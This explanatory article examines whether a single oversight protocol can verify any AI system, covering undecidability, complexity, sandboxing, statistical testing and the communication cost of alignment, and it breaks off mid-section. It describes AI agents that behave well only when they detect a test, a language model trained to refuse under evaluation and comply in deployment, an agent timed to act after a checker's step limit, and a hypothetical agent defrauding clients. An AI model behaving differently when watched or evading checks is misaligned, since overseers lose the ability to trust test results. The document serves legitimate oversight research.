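# Can one oversight protocol verify any AI system? Limits and conditions

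## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out what it does, judging whether that is what people want from it, and stepping in when it is not. Overseers do much of this through protocols, which are fixed procedures for examining or questioning a system and reaching a verdict. Mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, computer scientists have long studied what a single procedure can achieve when it must work without any assumptions about the program, helper or opponent it deals with. Their answers come from computability theory (which problems a computer can solve at all), complexity theory (how much time and memory a solution takes) and a newer theory of communication between machines that share no language.

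A financial advisory firm might receive an AI agent from a developer it has never dealt with. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions as well as writing text. This one would answer clients' questions and carry out transactions. The firm wants a procedure for deciding whether to rely on the agent, and it wants to reuse that procedure for agents from other unknown developers.

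*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of what such a firm has to fear. Over several weeks, an assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampered training data, a corrupted entry in the document store it consults, instructions an attacker hid in text it reads, a model update by the developer, or a weak check on the transaction tool. Several of these could arise after the firm had finished its inspection. A verdict on the model alone would not cover an update the developer installs a few days later, so the firm has to settle what "the agent" includes before it can ask whether any procedure can check it.

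### Three senses of "universal"

A universal procedure might be one that works for every system. The firm fixes a property, such as that the agent never moves a client's money without authorisation, and the procedure must give the right verdict for every agent. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines a "universal alignment verifier" in this sense. Each possible program has a number x, and φₓ is the function that program x computes, which maps its inputs to its outputs. An alignment property is a set P of such functions, those whose behaviour counts as acceptable. The verifier is an algorithm that takes any x and decides whether φₓ belongs to P.

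The problem is difficult because *one* procedure must be right about *every* program. For any single agent, a correct procedure trivially exists, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is right about that agent, even if nobody knows which.

The firm might instead want one procedure that works for every task, so that the same checker could handle a tax calculation, a piece of software and a letter to a client. AI developers tend to mean something closer to this. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) evaluates a checker called the Universal Verifier, which judges both the outcome and the agent's process in recorded runs on websites. Despite its name, the runs all come from agents that operate a computer. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that receive a rubric, a list of written criteria,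 with each piece of work. Its test set covers 24 investment-banking tasks and 2,464 criteria. Such a verifier can stay the same across tasks because much of the judgement was made by whoever wrote the criteria for each task.

The remaining sense concerns language. In *Universal semantic communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2008) asked whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully with no common language or background. They also had a practical motive. In a first draft, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) suggested that "universal communication protocols" might become attractive because agreeing on a common protocol for computers was becoming a burden. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) give the example of a computer that has to print an image without knowing which format the printer expects. The computer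 is the *user*, the party with a goal, and the printer is the *server*, the party whose help it seeks. A server is helpful if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it. A universal strategy achieves the goal with every helpful server, whatever its format or language.

This last definition is narrower than the word "universal" suggests. It applies to a fixed goal and covers only servers that could help at least one user. Goldreich and colleagues also think of the server as a party put there to help, and they wrote about computers and their users in general. Reading "user" as an overseer and "server" as an AI agent that may not be loyal is an inference from their theory.

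A procedure that is universal in one of these senses can be of little use in another. A strategy that can get any usable printer to print an image doesn't show whether the printer keeps a copy. A vendor who sells a checker for any task hasn't promised that it will work on an agent built to deceive it. The language sense looks least pressing for the advisory firm because the agent writes fluent English, but two parties can share English and still mean different things by "low risk". Whether one protocol can verify any AI system therefore depends on which sense of "any" is meant.

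### What the overseer can examine, and what it wants to know

An overseer can examine a system's code, collect samples of its behaviour, or put questions to it and study the answers. Which of these is possible depends largely on what the developer hands over, and auditors distinguish degrees of access. With black-box access, the overseer sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access opens up the internals, above all the weights, which are the numbers that training has set and that determine how the model responds. Most of what a theorist would call a modern AI system's "code" is in those numbers, and people can interpret few of them.

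Grey-box access lies between these, but the term has two meanings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to the deployment surface (logs, prompts, the document store and records of the agent's actions) without the weights. A company that deploys somebody else's model usually has this kind of access, so the advisory firm does too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. A firm that has negotiated "grey-box access" should check which of the two it has.

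Some of the most useful material is outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and the developer's own test results. It observes that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. The time allowed for evaluation also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

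An overseer with black-box access can sample the system's behavior on a set of cases or question the system. When questioning, the overseer can choose each question based on the last answer, demand reasons, and go back to a point that looked odd. Both methods may use the same interface, but questioning lets the overseer use the system's own abilities to check it.

The firm's question can be narrow or broad. It may want to know whether a particular answer is right. For example, if the agent states that a client owes 4,310 euros in fees, an employee can redo the sum. It may want to know whether a goal is being met, such as keeping a client's portfolio within an agreed risk limit over the year. The firm then needs to be able to test this as events unfold, an ability Goldreich and colleagues call sensing. Or it may want to know whether the agent will never do harm, which covers every situation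 the agent could meet, including those nobody has thought of. Gumbau Mezquita's convention is that a system has the property only if its behaviour is acceptable on every input, so a single violation refutes the claim.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) draws a similar distinction between narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions, and guarantees over open-ended conditions of use. It adds that in both cases the target has to be fixed in advance. A well-behaved system can cause harm by accident and a badly behaved one can happen to cause none, so an overseer who decides what was intended only after seeing the outcome isn't testing anything. The advisory firm would have to write down what it counts as harm before it examines the system.

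### Oversight and verification

Regulations often require "human oversight" of AI without saying what it consists of. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to fix this by distinguishing oversight from control. In their account, control is applied before or during operation to prevent failures, for example by setting a hard limit on transaction size. Oversight either takes place after the fact or is part of management and governance. It involves detecting failures, correcting them and giving people incentives to avoid more. It can be active, with a person watching and able to intervene, or passive, as when an alarm calls someone in. Oversight meant to prevent a failure still needs some means of control, because noticing a bad transaction does not stop it.

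Verification is narrower than oversight. It means checking a definite claim about a system or its output against a stated specification, such as the claim that a sum is correct or that a program never writes to a certain file. Verification can serve oversight, but much oversight, such as an appeals process or a liability rule, involves no verification. Nor does verification fit neatly under oversight in Manheim and Homewood's scheme, whichLists formal verification under control and audits before deployment under oversight. The advisory firm's check could be either. Both depend on the ability to recognise a failure, which Manheim and Homewood treat as the precondition of all oversight. They warn that a human in the loop who lacks the understanding to recognise one adds little.

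### Provers, verifiers and the cost of computing

Complexity theory has a precise model of a weak party that checks a strong one. The *verifier* checks a claim and usually has much less computing power than the system it checks. The *prover* tries to convince the verifier and may be dishonest. In the firm's case, the agent would be the prover, and the firm, or a program it trusts, would be the verifier. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) describes proofs of this kind, in which the verifier asks questions and accepts a very small chance of being wrong.

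A colour-blind verifier can test a prover's claim that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, a prover who can see them answers correctly every time. The protocol therefore has *completeness*, meaning that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover is honest and able. If the colours are the same, the prover can only guess, and has a 1/2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of passing 20 rounds. The protocol therefore also has *soundness*, meaning that the verifier has only a small probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does.

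("Verifier" in current AI engineering is a looser word. The rubric-based verifiers that Dücker and colleagues study are programs whose verdicts people compare with human judgements, and they come with a measured error rate on a set of examples. A proof of soundness covers cases that nobody has tried.)

Theorists measure the work of both parties by how it grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, and this is the usual model of feasible computation. Sorting n names by comparing every name with every other takes about n² comparisons, or 3,600 for 60 names. An algorithm that tries every possible selection from 60 names must check 2⁶⁰ cases, which would take more than 36 years at a billion cases a second.

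*NP* is the class of problems for which a yes answer has a proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, journal version, 1989) gives a standard example. To prove that a network of points and lines contains a tour that visits each point exactly once and returns to its start, a prover can show the verifier such a tour. The verifier can check it quickly even if finding it took a long time. Nobody knows a comparably short proof that a network has no such tour, so a no answer may be harder to prove to this kind of verifier than a yes answer. It is still an unproven conjecture that NP contains problems no polynomial-time algorithm solves, which would mean that finding a solution is sometimes harder than checking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* reports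 that many regard this conjecture as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

*PSPACE* contains the problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on an n-by-n board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A program can play through every possible game one after another, reusing the same memory, but the number of games grows exponentially.

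A problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete if it is among the hardest in its class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a proof system. Großmann gives two examples close to AI. Checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Checking whether a system with finitely many states obeys a rule about its behaviour over time, such as "every request eventually gets a reply", is PSPACE-complete.

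A question is *undecidable* if no algorithm can answer it correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and its undecidability implies that many questions about an agent's code are undecidable too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* distinguishes functions that are impossible to compute from those that are merely hard. A faster computer may help an overseer with a hard problem, but it will not make an undecidable one decidable. Undecidability is a property of the question across all inputs, so for many individual programs it can still be obvious whether they stop.

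### How a procedure can fail

If a procedure that issues verdicts accepts an agent it should reject, the advisory firm puts a dangerous agent in front of its clients. If it rejects an agent it should accept, the firm loses one that would have served it well. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities, including Charnock and colleagues, call the wrongful acceptance a false negative and the wrongful rejection a false positive, because a "positive" is the discovery of a danger rather than a passed test.

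The procedure may also give no answer, because it may run forever, need more time than anyone has, or stop and report an inconclusive result. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a verifier can be infallible (it never issues a false certificate), complete (it recognises every system that deserves a certificate) and tractable (it finishes within feasible time) all at once.

Each of these failures is easy to avoid on its own. A procedure can avoid accepting bad agents by rejecting every agent, avoid rejecting good ones by accepting every agent, and avoid both errors by running forever. But the firm has to decide by its launch date, even if the procedure hasn't given an answer. If it deploys the agent because the check found no problem in the time available, it has accepted an agent that nobody verified.

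## Deciding from its code whether a system is safe

Suppose the developer gives the advisory firm the agent's source code and weights, with no deadline for studying them, and the firm has stated exactly what it forbids, such as any transfer of a client's money without authorisation. Even under these favourable conditions, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever make such a transfer. The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in the 1930s.

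### From stopping to harm

Turing's result has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program H can take any program M and input x, always finish, and correctly report whether M stops on x. A programmer could then write another program, G, that takes a program's code as input and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. If it would, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops. When G is run on its own code, it therefore loops forever if H reports that it will stop, and stops if H reports that it will loop forever. Either way H is wrong about G, so H cannot exist.

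Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, carried this result over to harm. They start from any program M and any input x and build an agent that does two things in order:

1. It runs M on x, cut off from the outside world.
2. It then does something harmful, such as making an unauthorised transfer.

The agent can't harm anyone during the first step, because M has no way to act on the world. The agent goes on to make the transfer if and only if M stops on x, so it is harmful exactly when M stops. Anyone with a perfect checker of harm could therefore determine whether any program stops by writing the agent for that program, which takes only a few extra lines, and submitting it to the checker. Since no algorithm can determine this for every program, no program can be a perfect checker.

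The proof applies to any checker that is a program, however it works. The checker could read the code line by line, run it in a simulator or consult another AI, and it would still fail on some agent.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, states that there is no such number. The program is harmless if the conjecture is true and harmful if it is false. Its code is short and easy to read, but testing won't show which is the case, since there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. A checker that could correctly pass or fail every program would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other open question that can be written in this form.

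Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from harm to almost any other behaviour. It covers properties of the function a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for each input. Every such property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. The proof uses nearly the same agent. Take a program that runs forever without producing anything, and suppose that it counts as safe. Choose any program Q that counts as unsafe, and build an agent that runs M on x in silence and then behaves exactly like Q. If M never stops, the agent behaves like the silent program and is safe. If M stops, the agent behaves like Q and is unsafe. A checker for the property would again decide whether M stops. (If the silent program counts as unsafe, choose a safe Q instead.)

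The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita's example is whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is easy to decide. The firm could likewise check that an agent's code contains no call to the payment system, and such an agent would make no transfers. But the firm wants an agent that carries out transactions, so the agent's code must contain that call.

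### What a checker can give up

The firm would like a checker that is never wrong, always finishes and covers every program. It can have any two of these.

If the firm accepts that the check may never finish, it can run the agent in a simulator and wait for an unauthorised transfer. This check eventually flags every harmful agent and never flags a safe one. But if the agent is safe, the firm waits forever, because it can't distinguish a safe agent from a harmful one that has not acted yet. A better checker could also search for proofs that the agent is safe, which would clear many agents. Pérez-Acle proves that no such search clears every safe program, whatever kind of machine-checkable evidence it accepts.

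For some rules, even violations can be impossible to confirm. Pérez-Acle considers a confidentiality rule that requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Reports that match so far may still differ later. If one is shorter, the program may have leaked the secret by stopping early, or it may be about to publish the rest. He also considers a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. Past answers don't guarantee that the next customer will get one, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow.

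A firm that accepts some errors can have a checker run each program for a limited number of steps and approve it if nothing bad has happened. Pérez-Acle measured the error rate on 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, leaving out those whose status he could not establish. About 1.6% were unsafe. With a limit of eight steps, the checker missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. With a limit of 128 steps or more, it missed no unsafe programs. Random programs that do harm evidently tend to do it early. But a developer who knows that the limit is 128 steps can write an agent that does no harm until step 129.

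The firm could instead accept only agents written in a restricted form. A program without loops, for instance, finishes after running each instruction at most once, so a checker can in principle follow every path through it.

### The argument applied to superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds, is an "incomputable" problem. They assume that the superintelligence's program can simulate any other program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021 and drew a lot of press coverage.

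The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because Alfonseca and colleagues define containment narrowly. A machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would harm humans *and allows it to act otherwise*. Keeping the machine switched off, or blocking every action that nobody has proved harmless, prevents the harm but doesn't meet this definition. The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but not the many imperfect ones that err on the side of blocking.

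Alfonseca and colleagues also try to get from a theorem about all programs to a conclusion about one machine by assuming that the machine can simulate every program. But a machine with that ability can still be provably harmless. One example is an interpreter that runs any code it receives but has no connection to the outside world. Their own proof relies on this example to show that the first step of their agent can't hurt anyone. The conclusion does hold for a machine that carries out any instructions in its input, including the harmful operation.

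Alfonseca and colleagues also consider formal verification (mathematical proof), but reject it because it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation. This confuses the language with the program, since people often write simple, verifiable programs in such languages. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the more general point that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future AI systems.

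The 2026 journal article *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems (on the limits of what formal systems can prove) to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. That conclusion goes beyond those results, since a question that is undecidable in general can still have an obvious answer for a particular program.

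### Real machines are finite

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ᵇ steps, and from then on it repeats itself. A checker can therefore run it for 2ᵇ steps, and if it has done no harm by then, it never will. Strictly speaking, every question about the behaviour of a real AI model on real hardware is therefore decidable.

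Checking becomes impractically slow as a machine's memory grows. At a billion steps a second, checking a machine with 40 bits of memory takes about 18 minutes. Checking one with 100 bits, enough to store 12 characters of text, takes about 40 trillion years.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can judge every agent much faster than running it, though a cleverer checker might do so for many. Suppose every agent may run for at most T steps. Given any checker, a programmer can write an agent that runs the checker on the agent's own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. (A standard technique lets a program reconstruct its own code.) The agent opens the safe if the checker approves it and does nothing if the checker rejects it. If the verdict arrives while the agent still has time to act, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is right about every agent must therefore run for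 roughly T steps on some of them, about as long as running them would take. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers, each against the agent written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the agent for the full time was always right, and the seven faster ones were wrong at every limit.

Gumbau Mezquita's 2026 preprint argues that finiteness does not solve the problem. He agrees that an overseer can decide whether a system is safe in a single finite environment, but argues that the task is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the guarantee must hold in finite environments of every size, the question becomes undecidable again. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The proof represents a program's run as a grid of times and memory cells, with rules the grid must obey, including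 that the program stops somewhere on it. A finite grid that obeys the rules exists only if the program stops, so an algorithm that could tell which sets of rules have a finite solution would solve the halting problem.

He concludes that no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable all at once. In the part about PSPACE, he assumes, without deriving it, that safety requirements for a self-modifying agent need a particularly expressive logic, and he notes that not every requirement in that logic is hard to check. He also claims that some requirements need exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE (P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time), but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. The part about all finite environments matters little to a firm that will run the agent in one environment, unless the agent can change that environment or itself.

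Gumbau Mezquita addresses self-modification with a separate theorem. If a rule for updating programs turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and some further conditions hold, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next update will change its safety status. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property "has the same status after the update". It doesn't support his conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, because it rules out only an algorithm that works for every program under a given update rule. A particular agent could keep changing its behaviour and still have a lasting certificate if a verified filter checked every transfer and updates could not alter the filter.

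The preprint *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues, without relying on undecidability, that checking a system's safety requires too much computation. Its central claim is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, "no" answers have short proofs. Here, a single harmful input proves that a system is unsafe. The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every assignment of its variables. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, and no known method avoids exponential time on all formulas. The result assumes that the system is flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a given number of inputs, and that "safe" means no input leads to catastrophe.

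Yao defends this worst-case standard by arguing that a capable, misaligned AI would look for the rare situations in which safeguards fail. That is a good reason to care about every input. But the hardness result is a worst case over *systems*. It shows that some systems are hard to check, and an AI that looks for gaps in safeguards need not be one of them.

Yao is much less convincing in claiming that safe networks take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, so that training will almost never find one. The sketched proof changes a network's weights slightly to make it unsafe. That works for a network on the border between safe and unsafe, but if the inputs are bounded and the outputs stay well inside the safe range, a small enough change leaves the network safe. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear systems had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold, which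 is a small share but not zero. In June 2025 Yao described a machine-checked proof of the core theorems as still in progress.

Cryptography may set a harder limit, since Yao and others argue that someone can build a system with harmful behaviour that no efficient inspection will detect.

### Systems built to be checked

Pérez-Acle points out that the firm can do without a verdict on every program if it has a checkable set that includes all the programs it must admit and none that it must refuse. It can reject any program outside the set, even a safe one. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way, admitting only the programs it can prove safe. Under proof-carrying code, another established method, the developer has to find a proof of safety and send it with the program, so the recipient only has to check the proof.

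As a result, the firm will refuse some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this loss on very small machines, using the crude rule that the forbidden operation may not appear anywhere. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More refined rules admit more, but no sound set of rules admits every safe program. Consider a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Finding a certificate would mean that the rules had certified an unsafe program, which sound rules never do. The program therefore searches forever, does no harm and is never certified. The firm loses nothing by refusing this program, since nobody would want to use it. It does lose out when it refuses useful agents that are safe but too complicated for anyone to prove safe.

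*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) proposes that developers plan for verification from the start by building AI systems from parts that provably have a desired property, joined by operations that provably preserve it. The main example is halting. A standard neural network consists of additions, multiplications and simple functions that each take a fixed time, so any finite stack of layers also halts. If the input has L bits, a checker can then test all 2ᴸ possible inputs.

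That is infeasible even for a 125-character message, which has 1,000 bits. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output as the network produces it. A program they call a judge function tests the output, and if the output fails, the system returns a harmless substitute. The combined system's output therefore passes the test on every input, however the network behaves. The firm could block every transfer that lacks a valid authorisation this way.

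The guarantee covers only what the judge function checks, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this function is the main difficulty in practice. A program can recognise a missing authorisation. It is much harder to write one that recognises when an assistant is steering a client toward a fraudulent product, because the assistant does this in ordinary sentences, some of which may be true.

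Developers cap the length of a language model's response, so a single call always finishes, but an agent may keep calling the model forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, but that seems too high to be tractable, since a computer running a billion steps a second would need 38 million years to reach it.

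They also claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true only if the inputs are also limited. For example, a program could receive a number n, run M on x for n steps, and do harm if M has stopped by then. This program halts for every n, but knowing that it is harmless for every n requires knowing that M never stops on x. Fixing the input length, as in their neural network example, removes this problem. Even then, as they say, a system that halts is not necessarily aligned, though a computer could in principle check whether it is.

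Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues' approach can check only one configuration at a time, which is not enough for a system that can rewrite itself. But if an agent's weights and tools are fixed, the firm needs to check only one configuration.

A more serious difficulty is that few of the properties people care about still hold when parts are combined. Halting does if the number of parts is finite, but confidentiality does not. A component that reads client files and one that sends e-mail may each be harmless alone, yet leak data when someone connects them. Melo and colleagues do not show how to build a language model from parts that preserve such a property, and they leave the application to language models for future work.

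### One trained network

The agent the firm is considering is a particular network with fixed weights. One pass through it always finishes, and its input has a maximum length, so undecidability does not apply to that pass, but the computation needed to verify it can still be a problem. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues on an idealised form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Verifying even simple properties of such networks is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case it takes memory exponential in the size of the problem. Großmann adds that such results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

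No theorem here settles whether a given trained network is one of the hard cases. The hard cases in the proofs were built deliberately, with an unsolved puzzle or a copy of the checker inside, and it isn't obvious that training would produce anything similar. Pérez-Acle's results on random programs suggest that such cases are rare when nobody creates them on purpose. But he drew instructions uniformly at random, which is nothing like training a network, and he warns that his figures are not evidence of how deployed agents behave. A malicious developer could certainly build a hard case, especially after learning how the firm's checker works.

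The theorems apply more directly to the code that agents write. In Pérez-Acle's setting, an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper must decide whether to run them. The assistant uses a general-purpose language, so the gatekeeper may receive any program. If the gatekeeper sets a time limit, the question becomes decidable, but a check that is always right takes about as long as running the program. The gatekeeper may as well run the program in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and block any forbidden operation it attempts, which requires no prediction from the code. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this is control rather than oversight, and it works only for operations that the sandbox can detect as they happen.

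Pérez-Acle also advises people who write rules to require a visible action from the program, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. A finite record can confirm that an agent asked for authorisation before its first transfer, but not that it never makes an unauthorised one. A rule that requires only the first request is easier to check because it demands less. An agent can comply with it and still skip the request before its next transfer.

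All of these proofs treat harm as a specified operation that anyone can identify when it occurs, an assumption Pérez-Acle lists as one of the limits of his model. A call to a payment system is such an operation, but no weight in a trained network is labelled "mislead the client". In practice, even an overseer with complete access to a network learns about its behaviour mostly by running it.

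## Certifying a system from samples of its behaviour

The advisory firm runs the agent on 3,000 simulated client requests, and the agent never makes an unauthorised transfer. If each request independently has probability p of leading to an unauthorised transfer, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. An agent at that limit would make about 1,000 unauthorised transfers in a million requests.

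A test of this size nearly always misses much rarer failures. If the true failure rate is one in a million, a test of 3,000 requests has a 99.7% chance of missing the failure, but a million real requests have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/p independent tests to have probability 1 − η of seeing a failure of probability p at least once. Detecting a one-in-a-million failure with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3 million tests.

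### When tests differ from use

The calculation assumes that someone recognises every failure, but some benchmarks contain faulty tests. It also assumes that test requests resemble real ones. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

He also calculates how far off an evaluator can be if a system fails only when a trigger is present, which happens with probability a in tests and b in use. After m random tests, any estimate of the failure rate in use has a worst-case expected error of at least (b/4)(1 − a)ᵐ. If the trigger appears in one test in 100,000 but in half of all real uses, this bound is still about 12 percentage points after 3,000 tests. The tests have probably not included the trigger, so the results look the same as those of a system that never fails.

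An AI system may also be able to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that models notice tests without being asked, or that they behave differently when they do.

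### Different policies, identical results

A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, given everything it has observed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that test results may fail to identify the policy behind them. His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes only a finite set of the possible interactions.
2. The policies under consideration include some that can depend on cues correlated with being tested.
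3. At least two of these policies behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to those interactions can distinguish the two policies. In the proof, the probability of a test transcript is a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and of the system's responses, averaged over the cues the system might pick up. Every factor is the same for both policies, so any given set of results has the same probability under both, however often the evaluator repeats the test.

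The result follows largely from the third assumption, which already states that the policies match wherever the evaluator looks. Santos-Grueiro illustrates how this assumption can hold with agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid containing deadly lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. An evaluator who applied the sampling calculation to the second agent's test results would have put its failure rate at no more than about 0.014%.

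Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to switch policies depending on its instructions. It had to output a label for refusing the request when the instructions at the start of a conversation announced an evaluation, and a label for complying when they announced deployment. On new requests with the same announcements, it chose the right label every time. When he reworded the announcements, it chose the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. He takes this as a further sign that test results are fragile. An evaluator who reworded the instructions would also soon have noticed something odd about this model.

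One objection is that training favours simple policies, which makes a hidden switch unlikely. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 examples and standard training methods were enough to produce one. Because he put the switch into the training data himself, his experiment shows that a model can learn such a policy, but not how often one would arise in a model trained for something else.

The theorem rules out inferring a unique policy from a clean test record. It doesn't imply that a system with a clean record is deceptive, and Santos-Grueiro says that testing remains indispensable. A test can still find violations. The firm also doesn't need to know the exact policy, because many different policies never make an unauthorised transfer and it would accept any of them. But an unacceptable policy may fit the same results, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of that.

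Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system can change its behaviour between tests and use. Let R be the setting (test or use), Z everything the system can observe, and I(Z;R) the information that Z carries about R. For any set of actions, the probability that the system takes one of them differs between the two settings by at most √(2·I(Z;R)), with information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If tests look exactly like use, I(Z;R) is zero and so is the difference. The bound guarantees a difference of at most one percentage point only if the system's observations carry no more than about 0.00007 bits about the setting, whereas a plain announcement of the setting carries one bit. The tests that Li and colleagues studied almost certainly reveal far more than 0.00007 bits.

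He concludes that evaluators need to look inside the model, because two policies that act alike in tests may compute their actions differently. He doesn't claim that current tools can reliably detect such differences. His formula also suggests making tests harder to recognise. The grid agent would have failed its test if the evaluator had removed the guardrails from half the layouts, but the evaluator would first have had to suspect that guardrails mattered.

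### Agreeing on many objectives

An unauthorised transfer is a clearly defined failure. But the firm also wants the agent to be candid, discreet and prudent, and the agent may interpret these terms differently from the firm. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication it takes to remove such differences.

His framework has M objectives and N agents, counting people and AI systems. Each objective j has a finite set of possible states and a function fⱼ that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. If the objective is discretion, a state might describe who is asking about which client's account, and the score might measure how acceptable it is to answer. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about how likely the states are. The agents then exchange messages, and each message rules out some states a recipient had thought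 possible.

The process succeeds when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. So ε is the tolerated disagreement and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. (Nayebi allows a separate ε and δ for each objective.)

His general lower bound states that there exist objectives, state spaces and starting beliefs for which *any* protocol must exchange

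Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits.

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant multiple of". The bound holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. It is a worst-case result, so particular objectives may need much less.

An earlier version, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, contains a full proof. In its example, every agent holds a number drawn at random from a wide range, and the score depends on the sum. An agent needs at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits about another's number to narrow it down enough to agree reliably. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5.6 bits per objective for each pair of agents.

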